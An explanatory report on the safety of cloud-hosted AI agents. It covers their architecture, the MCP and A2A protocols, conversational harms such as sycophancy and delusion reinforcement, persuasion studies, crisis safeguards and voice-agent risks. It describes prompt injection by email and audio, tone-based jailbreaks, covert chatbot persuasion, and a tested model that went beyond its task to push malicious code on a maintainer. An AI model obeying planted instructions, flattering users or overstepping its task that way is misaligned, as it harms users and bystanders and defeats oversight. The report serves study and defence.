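# Safety of cloud-hosted AI agents that deal with people and other agents

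## What is a cloud-hosted agent, and what does hosting change?

A cloud-hosted agent is an AI model that runs as an online service and that someone has set up to carry out tasks over many steps. It keeps a memory between conversations, uses software tools, talks with people by text, voice or camera, and answers messages from other agents. An ordinary chatbot waits after each answer, but an agent takes actions such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet, then continues based on the result, often with nobody watching.

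OpenAI launched "dots", a typical cloud-hosted agent product, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working while its user is away, according to 爱范儿's Chinese report on the launch, *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). Users can also phone their dots. In the report's example, a rival firm releases a competing product after office hours, the user calls the dot, and by morning it has reworked the launch plan and the publicity material. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) calls this sort of work "ongoing responsibilities". Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) groups dots with Grok Bots, Muse and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone can read its code to see how such an agent works.

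### The parts

A cloud-hosted agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images or sound) and produces more text. On its own, the model has no mailbox or calendar and retains nothing between requests. Surrounding software supplies these, gathers the text the model needs, sends it to the model, reads the output and carries out the actions the model requests. A request from the model for an action, such as sending an email or searching the web, is called a tool call.

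*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the other parts in a handful of OpenClaw agents that researchers tried to break. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine (a slice of a rented server that behaves like a separate computer) with 20 gigabytes of storage. It communicated through an email account and the chat service Discord. Its memory was a folder of text files: long-term notes, daily logs, and files containing its persona, its operating instructions and a profile of its user. The software pasted the persona, instructions and profile into the model's input on every turn. The agents could edit any of these files, including the operating instructions, so a remark in one conversation could change how an agent behaved in all later ones.

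The software also woke the agent on a timer, every 30 minutes, and told it to work through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed "OK", which the software discarded. Other jobs ran at set hours, such as a briefing at seven each morning. Outside events can start an agent too. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), another Chinese account of the September launch, lists automations that begin when a connected service sends a signal.

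Agents vary in how much they use this freedom. In the *Agents of Chaos* set-up, timers often failed to fire, people started most of the activity, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after their owners told them to act alone. But that was in February 2026, with the models of the time and buggy software. Companies now sell agents on the promise that they need no supervision.

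### One email, from arrival to reply

Suppose Ana has an agent with access to her mail and calendar. Ben, who works at another firm, writes to ask whether Thursday's meeting could move to Friday at ten.

1. The email lands in the mailbox. Nothing happens until the timer fires or the mail service sends a signal.
2. The software puts together the model's input: Ana's instructions, her profile, some notes from memory, a list of the available tools, and Ben's email. To the model this is one long run of text.
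3. The model produces a tool call, a request to look up Friday in Ana's calendar. The software runs it and adds the answer to the text.
4. Friday at ten is free. The model now has to settle whether this is a routine request or one for Ana to see. If routine, it produces a second call, which moves the meeting.
5. A third call sends Ben a confirmation.
6. The agent writes a line in the day's log, perhaps that Ben prefers Fridays, and stops until the next wake-up.

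The whole sequence of messages, reasoning and actions is called the agent's trajectory. Most of it is routine, which is why people want an agent to handle it. Problems can start at step 2, where a stranger's words enter the same input as the instructions of the person in charge, and only the model's training and a few labels distinguish them. Step 4 depends on the model's judgement. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents answered routine mail on their own and passed odd or suspicious messages to their humans, but the model decided which messages were which. Step 6 matters because whatever goes into memory becomes input again later.

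Current agents can also give different outputs for identical inputs, as an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out. The same email from Ben might go straight through on Monday but lead the agent to ask Ana a question on Tuesday.

### Who has authority over the agent

The provider is the company that runs the underlying model as a service, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is the person or firm that configures the agent and holds administrative control of it. A user talks to the agent with the operator's permission, and the principal is whoever the agent acts for. An outsider can send it messages but has no authority over it. Ana is operator, user and principal, and Ben is an outsider. In a company, these roles are divided among different parties. OpenAI also offers "specialist dots" for accounting, marketing and legal work, which a business sets up centrally.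 The business is then the operator and principal, and the employee is only a user. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, also allows for artificial principals, as when one agent hands part of its job to another.

Shapira and colleagues call the operator the "owner" and everyone without administrative control a "non-owner", a category that includes both users and outsiders. They also warn that, for all these roles, the name displayed on a message does not prove the sender's authority.

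Users and outsiders can attack an agent in different ways. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In a prompt injection, an agent takes text, sound or an image from an outsider as an instruction. For example, if Ben's note about Friday had contained a hidden order to forward Ana's mail, and the agent had obeyed it, that would have been a prompt injection.

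### How agents connect to tools and to each other

For the calendar lookup in step 3, the agent's software and the calendar need a common format. The most widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool call in MCP is a short structured message containing the tool's name and the details of the request. The example in the July 2026 release notes calls a tool named "search" with the word "otters". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees several of these standards, MCP began as a way for an application to communicate with a program on the same computer. Many calls now cross the internet between companies that have no prior relationship.

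The July version has two features that affect safety. Each request carries the tool's name on the outside, so a company's gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the contents. A tool can also pause during a call to ask the user for confirmation. The database company Supabase wants to use this before its tools create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. The tool's developer decides whether it asks for confirmation.

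The other standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", which lists its abilities and its address in a standard format. Other agents can then use the card to hand it tasks with no human in between. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says more than 150 organisations support the standard and gives examples already in production: the assistant on Huawei's phones hands long tasks to agents inside apps, and shopping agents deal with merchants' agents over prices and orders.

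Since March 2026, agents have been able to sign their cards cryptographically. A signature helps establish who published the card, but not whether the agent is competent or honest. According to a separate explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, the standard also doesn't cover what the other agent does inside its own process. Ana's agent could delegate a travel booking and get back a perfectly formatted result with no information about how it was produced. A further problem, according to SIPRI's essay, is that no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to test how one laboratory's agents behave with another's.

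### Why "open-ended" is the hard part

A cloud-hosted agent is open-ended, which here means that nobody can list its inputs or tasks in advance. It accepts any sentence, in any language, from anyone who has its address, and its operator may ask it for anything its tools allow. A bank's payment system is also online at all hours and takes requests from strangers, but it accepts only a short list of requests with fixed fields, so its engineers can write a test for each.

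Restricting what agents may say and hear could fix this, and is probably the right answer for some jobs, but it would also limit what agents can do. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents need free-form communication to generalise across tasks. An agent that could only process meeting requests in an approved format would be no more flexible than a booking form.

### What hosting gives, and what it costs

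Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can log inputs and outputs across all its customers and run a monitor, an automatic system that flags or stops harmful activity. If the same strange message reached a thousand agents in one afternoon, it would look like a campaign to the provider, even though each operator would see only one odd message. The provider can also replace a faulty model for every agent that calls it at once, suspend an abusive customer's account or, in the extreme case, stop the service. A company that sells programs for people to install on their own machines usually has much less power to do these things.

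They have gaps, though. A provider that supplies only the model has a record of the model's inputs and outputs, which leaves out much of what happens on the operator's machine and everything inside other people's agents. The provider doesn't always keep that record, either. OpenAI's September announcements included a service called Private Intelligence that, according to 赛博禅心, allows safety review without storing the content. That is good for privacy, but it presumably leaves investigators less to read after an incident. Updating the model also doesn't remove a bad instruction from an agent's files, so the improved model will read it on the next wake-up just as the old one did.

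The same arrangement also creates risks. Anyone who has an agent's email address can write to it, including people who mean harm and other agents that have gone wrong. The agent also runs unattended. If Ana's agent misreads a message at three in the morning and a timer runs it every half hour, it can build on the mistake in ten more turns by eight o'clock.

Finally, thousands of agents can run on the same model and share its weaknesses. If an attacker finds an input that works on one, it has a good chance of working on the others, though random variation and different instructions reduce that chance a little. Human assistants make different mistakes from one another, so a trick that fools one may well fail on the next. Central updates spread a repair in a day, but they can spread a new fault just as fast.

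### When no developer is watching

Most of these benefits depend on who runs the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so customers reach Claude through Anthropic or through cloud companies that offer it under agreement. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on a rented server. The developer then has no logs and cannot push a correction or suspend an account. The firm that rents out the server can still switch off the machine, but it does not normally read the conversations.

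Both kinds are in common use. In *Agents of Chaos*, two of the six named agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, all with the same OpenClaw software. Ben could not tell from an email address which kind had answered him. A careful operator can supervise an open-weight agent by keeping logs and installing monitors, and some operators have good reasons to keep their data away from a provider. But the quality of supervision then depends on the operator, who may be a bank or a criminal.

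### How widely people use agents

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Codex, a programming agent, had more than 5 million weekly users. In July, OpenAI announced 10 million for Codex and the newer ChatGPT Work combined. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) noted that this figure was self-reported and counted weekly users, not paid seats. By 29 September, the two products had passed 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, and it excludes dots, which launched the same day.

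At this scale, rare faults become regular events. If each of those 35 million people handed over one task a week and one task in a million went badly wrong, one company's products would produce 35 bad outcomes every week.

The tasks are also getting longer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and academics, studied Codex usage in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users also manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone managing three agents on tasks that long is probably not following each agent's work as it happens.

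Figures for businesses are less reliable. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Even in IT, the function where scaling was most common, only 12% of all respondents were scaling agents. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

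These respondents are almost certainly keener on AI than the average firm. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI somewhere, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that only 17% to 20% of American businesses used any AI between December and May. Part of that gap comes from how surveys count firms. In a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026), estimates of AI adoption ranged from 18% when every firm counts once to 78% in another survey that weights firms by their number of employees. The rise from 27% to 40% is decent evidence that large companies are moving quickly, but 40% is a poor estimate of the share of businesses that run agents today.

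## How can talking with an agent harm a person?

An agent can harm people through conversation alone. It can agree with a delusion, mishandle a suicidal crisis, take the place of friends, give bad advice confidently, or persuade someone of a view they would otherwise reject. Most of the evidence comes from ChatGPT, which many people use as a plain chatbot, but it probably applies to agents too, because they run on the same models. An agent's memory and its ability to message people first should make some of these problems worse.

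### How the harm builds up

Suppose a man tells his agent that a drone seems to be following him. The agent reasonably replies that this sounds unsettling and suggests noting the times. He comes back with a list, and the agent helps him look for a pattern. By the fortieth message they have a name for the pattern and a theory about the neighbour. All of that text is now part of the model's input, and models tend to continue in the same vein. A reply that questions the whole story therefore becomes less likely as the conversation goes on. If the agent has also written "drone follows him, mostly evenings" into its memory, next week's conversation starts from that claim. Checking a single reply would not reveal the problem, because each one looks polite and helpful.

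Models also tend to agree with users because companies train them partly on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. The people most at risk are probably those who were already unwell. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites experts who warn that chatbots can reinforce harmful thought patterns, particularly in users with a history of mental health problems. Another news report, *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of Manic or Psychotic Crisis Every Week*, describes people who were hospitalised, got divorced or died after long, intense conversations with ChatGPT. Some of their relatives allege that the chatbot fuelled the delusions. Such cases are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how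 often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot.

A suicidal crisis can be hard to see in any single message. A woman might ask her agent on Monday to find a new home for her dog, on Wednesday to cancel her subscriptions, and on Friday to draft letters for her sisters to open later. Each request is an ordinary errand. A friend who heard all three would worry and call her, but a filter that checks each message separately for explicit talk of suicide would flag none of them.

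Long conversations are risky even when the danger is explicit. If 99% of a model's replies were fine and its failures were independent, a conversation with a hundred replies would still have a 63% chance of containing a bad one. Real failures probably cluster, because a bad reply stays in the input and makes another more likely. At the same overall error rate, clustering means that fewer conversations go wrong, but the ones that do contain more bad replies.

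Bad advice can build up when an agent saves its guesses as facts. Say Ana tells her agent that she is always tired. The agent suggests that she may be short of iron and records "Ana: low iron" in its log. A month later she asks about headaches, and the agent treats its earlier guess as a fact. It might recommend a stronger supplement, or order one. A reviewer who saw only that reply and the notes behind it would have little reason to object, because the advice is consistent with the notes.

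Dependence on an agent can harm a person even when every reply is good. A lonely person might get warm, sensible answers night after night and, after some months, stop calling friends. The harm comes from the hours spent with the agent and what they replaced, so it can't be found by reading single messages. OpenAI similarly defines unhealthy reliance as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

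### How many people show signs of distress

The best-known prevalence figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed signs of each problem. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these percentages into numbers of people using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, so the last column below gives the numbers for September 2026, assuming the shares stayed the same.

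| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, October 2025 | People, September 2026, if the share held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

That assumption is doubtful. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new count of weekly users in February but no new percentages, and the company has replaced its models several times since the original estimate. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. One person can also show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

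Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 6 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 healthy users. It will flag about 16 people, of whom 10 are healthy. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, where it compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease. A detector can also miss a man whose delusion reads like an exciting research project, and it cannot count people who never mention how they feel.

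Even perfect counts wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any service with a billion users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for unrelated reasons. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, since it is available at any hour and they don't expect it to judge them. So the figures could be high even if ChatGPT left every user slightly better off. They do show how many people a bad reply could reach, which is reason enough to care about the replies.

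### Whether the replies are getting better

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. The evidence for this varies in quality. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automatic grader scored the new model as 92% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, against 27% for the previous version of GPT-5, which would mean almost 90% fewer failures. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations, they found 39% fewer undesirable answers on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

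The two sets of numbers have different baselines, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. Separate evidence supports giving more weight to the clinicians' judgments. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) worked with 100 mental health professionals to build *CounselBench*, a test of how models answer real patients' questions. They found that models used as graders consistently overrated the answers and missed safety problems that the human experts caught. The clinicians are imperfect judges too, since OpenAI's experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

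OpenAI also built a set of long conversations on self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to fail them, and reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It called long conversations "a particularly challenging setting". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that these tests overstate the everyday error rate because the company built them around cases its models were handling badly. By February 2026 it was also simulating extended mental health conversations, which is closer to how these problems develop, though the simulated messages are still guesses at what a real person would write late in a conversation.

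### The loneliness trial

To find out whether talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers need to assign people to different kinds of use at random. OpenAI and MIT researchers did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The 981 participants used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

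None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The trial detected no difference between voice and text, or between personal and impersonal conversations. An earlier version of the paper reported some advantages for voice over text at low levels of use. People still quote that result, but the current version doesn't support it.

People who chose to use the chatbot more fared consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more, or found it more socially attractive, also had higher dependence and more problematic use. The trial can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Lonely people may instead talk to chatbots more. Both could be true, with loneliness leading to more use and more use leading to fewer evenings out.

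The null result has limits. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about how having one compares with having none. With about 109 people in each of the nine combinations of conditions, it could have missed a small effect. It also lasted only four weeks, and dependence might take a year to develop. Still, the trial is decent evidence that a warm voice or a personal topic doesn't quickly make an ordinary adult dependent.

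### Persuasion

Researchers have much better experiments on persuasion, and at first sight the two most important ones from 2026 disagree.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a question such as whether to keep the monarchy. They then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

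| Persuader | Who they were | Shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including 4 world champions | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
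| AI | Several leading models | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them see what the AI would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage over the human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Checking replies one at a time would therefore miss most of the problem. Each claim could be true and the whole conversation could still be one-sided, because the AI chose which facts to mention. The accuracy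 of the claims also varied widely between models.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 17 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6 pence.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single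 open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The open conversation in the second study worked very well, which agrees with the first study. The covert version failed because it had to wait for a relevant topic to come up, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

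That seems right for chatbots, but less certain for agents. An agent that runs on a timer can raise a subject itself, and one that manages a person's calendar and reads the news for them has more chances to do so than a chatbot that waits for questions. The user can still ignore it, and people usually don't bother to argue about a subject like pensions with an agent that manages their calendar.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that although every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to this technology, there is no evidence of it working in practice. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic predictions, but a weaker one to claims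 of small effects, since a one-point shift in an election would be very hard to trace to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues share some of this doubt because they paid participants for a quarter of an hour of attention, which campaigns can't easily do.

An agent often needs to persuade only one person to do one thing, so elections may also be the wrong place to look for harmful persuasion. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an incident in the British institute's own testing that summer. A model working on a security challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Fraudsters also want to be able to persuade individuals in this way.

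The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested how people respond when an AI argues for or against their existing political views. Arguing against those views lowered people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, while arguing for them had no measurable effect. This result makes it less likely that agreeable agents slightly radicalise everyone, but someone in the early stages of psychosis may well respond differently from a survey participant considering housing policy.

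### The case that talking helps

Defenders of these products argue that people benefit from them, and there is evidence for this. In *CounselBench*, professionals made 2,000 evaluations of answers from GPT-4, LLaMA 3, Gemini and human therapists who answered questions online, and often rated the models' answers higher than the therapists'. Newer models are presumably better. An agent is also free or cheap and available at any hour, and many people realistically have no one else to turn to.

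The same professionals frequently flagged the models' answers for unauthorised medical advice. Answers can therefore be kind, clear and on average better than human ones, and still include advice that only a doctor should give. The professionals judged how good the answers looked and did not measure whether patients recovered. They also judged only single answers to single questions, so the test provides little evidence about the comfort or harm that might come from months of conversation.

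Persuasion can also do good. The donations in Hackenburg's experiment went to a children's charity, and people said the AI had taught them more than the canvassers had. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, much of what these models do is closer to teaching. The covert chatbot in the eight-week study is harder to defend because its users didn't know it favored one side.

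Most conversations about feelings do not involve an emergency. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, which left a gap in knowledge about how models handle everyday stress or a difficult relationship. A model that answered every sad remark with a hotline number would score well on some safety tests but would not help most of its users.

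### What safeguards exist

The basic safeguard is referral. OpenAI trains its models to direct people in crisis to helplines, and it reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In its published example of how a model should respond to delusions, a frightened user writes, after many earlier messages, that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model answers that nothing in the sky can do that, offers a breathing exercise and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. The tests above measure whether the model gives such an answer, but they don't measure what matters, which is whether the person calls anyone.

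Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have also been able to name a "trusted contact". OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, says the company may notify this person if its automatic systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The user has to set this up in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the feature was difficult to find and that someone in a crisis might struggle to set it up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

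OpenAI introduced a separate mode for teenagers in August 2026. It switches on when a user gives an age under 18 or the system classifies them as probably under 18. The mode limits sensitive topics and lets parents link their accounts to receive alerts. Such an age check can mistake an adult for a child or, worse, a child for an adult.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" based on more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But the outside testers received no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Tech Times UK reported only two parent alerts across 450 prompts (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just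 Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

OpenAI disputes this. According to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese outlet relaying a Reuters report, the company replied that linking accounts can take several hours and that most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. Both sides may be partly right. Either way, a parent who links an account because they are worried tonight could wait hours for an alert, or perhaps weeks if the testers are right.

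Reminders to take a break are the other common safeguard. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that nearly half of the teenagers who saw one paused or left within five minutes. Many of them would have left anyway, and the figure has no comparison group of teenagers who saw no reminder, so the effect could be large or close to zero. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, as Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports. The average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but dependence, if it happens, will be mostly among those who use it for hours at a stretch.

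## What do voice and vision add to the risk?

Voice and video make an agent harder to supervise. A spoken reply has to start within a second or two, which leaves little time to check it. A transcript of a call also misses details such as a shaking voice or a second person in the room. Microphones and cameras pick up whatever is nearby, so the agent's input can include sound from a radio, text on a poster or the voice of a guest in the kitchen.

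Voice is already common. More than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to an OpenAI figure in DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

The older design is a chain of three programs. Say Ana phones her agent and asks it to cancel Friday's dentist appointment.

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript.
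2. A language model reads the transcript, makes the tool call that cancels the appointment, and writes a reply.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

A safety filter fits easily into this chain. The same software that providers use for typed chat can check Ana's words before the model acts on them, and the whole reply before she hears any of it. However, the chain adds delay, because the programs wait for one another, and it loses everything about Ana's voice except the words.

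A single speech-to-speech model replaces the chain. Software converts the incoming sound into numbers, which the model processes directly to produce new sound. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* presents this as a way to avoid the chain's delays and fragile handoffs. Many newer models are also "full-duplex", meaning they can listen and speak at the same time, so Ana can interrupt.

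A filter has less information to check when the model works directly from audio. The provider can run a separate speech recogniser and check its transcript, but the model doesn't use that transcript. If the recogniser outputs "fifteen" where the model interprets the word as "fifty", the filter approves one request and the agent carries out another.

Many products mix the two designs. Alibaba's technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice system in which one model decides when to speak, a second takes in sound and writes the reply as text, and a third component voices the text. The caller's tone remains an input, and a filter can still check the written reply.

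OpenAI's GPT-Live, launched in July 2026, keeps talking to the user while another model does the harder work. At launch that model was GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) notes that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. That is reassuring when OpenAI chooses the model, but developers who build on the newer GPT-Live-1.1 can choose their own background model, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reported in November. A well-tested voice model could therefore pass work to a model with weaker safeguards.

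### Little time to check

People in conversation usually answer each other within a fraction of a second. The four voice models that Alibaba tested took between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds to start an ordinary reply, and any check that runs before the reply adds to the wait.

Some checks are quick enough to use during a phone call. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured a filter on incoming speech that added only 0.136 seconds. The language model they used to grade finished replies mostly took between half a second and a second, a long time to add to every turn of a call.

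Replies are harder to check than requests. A 40-word answer takes about 16 seconds to say, and the provider can either hold it back until a filter has checked all of it or check it while it plays. GPT-Live checks during playback, and if the system detects something unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI can also halt conversations on GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers, according to its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

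Interrupting the agent works well against some harms, such as instructions for making a poison, which are much less useful with the second half missing. Interruption does little about a cruel remark to a suicidal caller, who has already heard it. Ending the call could also make things worse, because the caller would experience it as the agent hanging up on them.

### What a transcript leaves out

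If a woman says "I'm fine, I just want to sleep" while crying, she just seems tired in the transcript. A child's transcribed words could pass for an adult's. If an old man phones his bank's agent while someone beside him whispers what to say, the speech recogniser may drop the whisper or transcribe both voices as one speaker.

A model that takes in sound can in principle use cues in a speaker's voice. Alibaba trains its model to respond to hesitation, fatigue and crying. The best safety argument for speech-to-speech models is that the crises hardest to spot in text may be easier to spot in a voice.

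Transcription errors are a smaller problem. Alibaba's model gets 1% to 2% of words wrong on standard English recordings and about 4% on average across 14 languages, so a filter that runs on such a transcript gets nearly all the words, at least when the recording is clean.

Tests and filters that work only from text miss how an agent sounds. An agent could say "of course I care about you" in a bored or mocking voice, and a grader that reads the transcript would pass it. Alibaba ran most of its safety tests with speech as input and text as output, so those tests would also miss problems with the agent's tone of voice.

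### Sounds from other people

A voice agent also has to work out who is talking to it. Alibaba ran a public benchmark, Full-Duplex-Bench, that includes background speech. GPT-Realtime-2 responded to that speech 72% of the time, Alibaba's previous model 73%, and its new model 13%. When the user spoke to someone else, GPT-Realtime-2 answered 60% of the time and Alibaba's new model 3%. Alibaba was testing its own product, so the results deserve some suspicion, but the drop from 73% to 13% suggests that developers can fix much of this problem.

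Most of these unwanted replies are just annoying, but they matter more when the agent has tools. If Ben is visiting Ana and says "just cancel Friday" into his own phone, her agent may cancel Ana's Friday plans. Ben is an outsider, but his speech, unlike his emails, doesn't come with a sender's address to show that.

Agents also mishear the people they are supposed to obey. On another version of the benchmark, GPT-Realtime-2 chose the right tool 96% of the time but got the details of the tool call right only 66% of the time. Alibaba's new model scored 94% and 63%. Numbers, similar names and the word "not" are easy to mishear. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI told developers GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and digits more reliably. An agent can also read the details back before it acts, which would probably prevent many of these errors.

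Outsiders can deliberately plant instructions in audio. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hijacked 13 models this way, with average success rates of 79% to 96%. They also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions.

### Tone can change whether a model refuses

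*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) tested whether tone alone affects safety. The researchers played Qwen2-Audio, an older open-weight model, recordings of a synthetic voice speaking each of 95 harmful requests in several ways, with the wording unchanged. The model gave harmful answers to 4 of the requests when the voice was neutral, 32 when it was fast, 35 when it was angry and 38 when it was panicked.

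That is a very large effect from a change that would not appear in a transcript. It is probably because developers do most safety training with text or calm speech, and the model's refusals carry over badly to other ways of speaking. This is unfortunate because people in real trouble are more likely to sound panicked.

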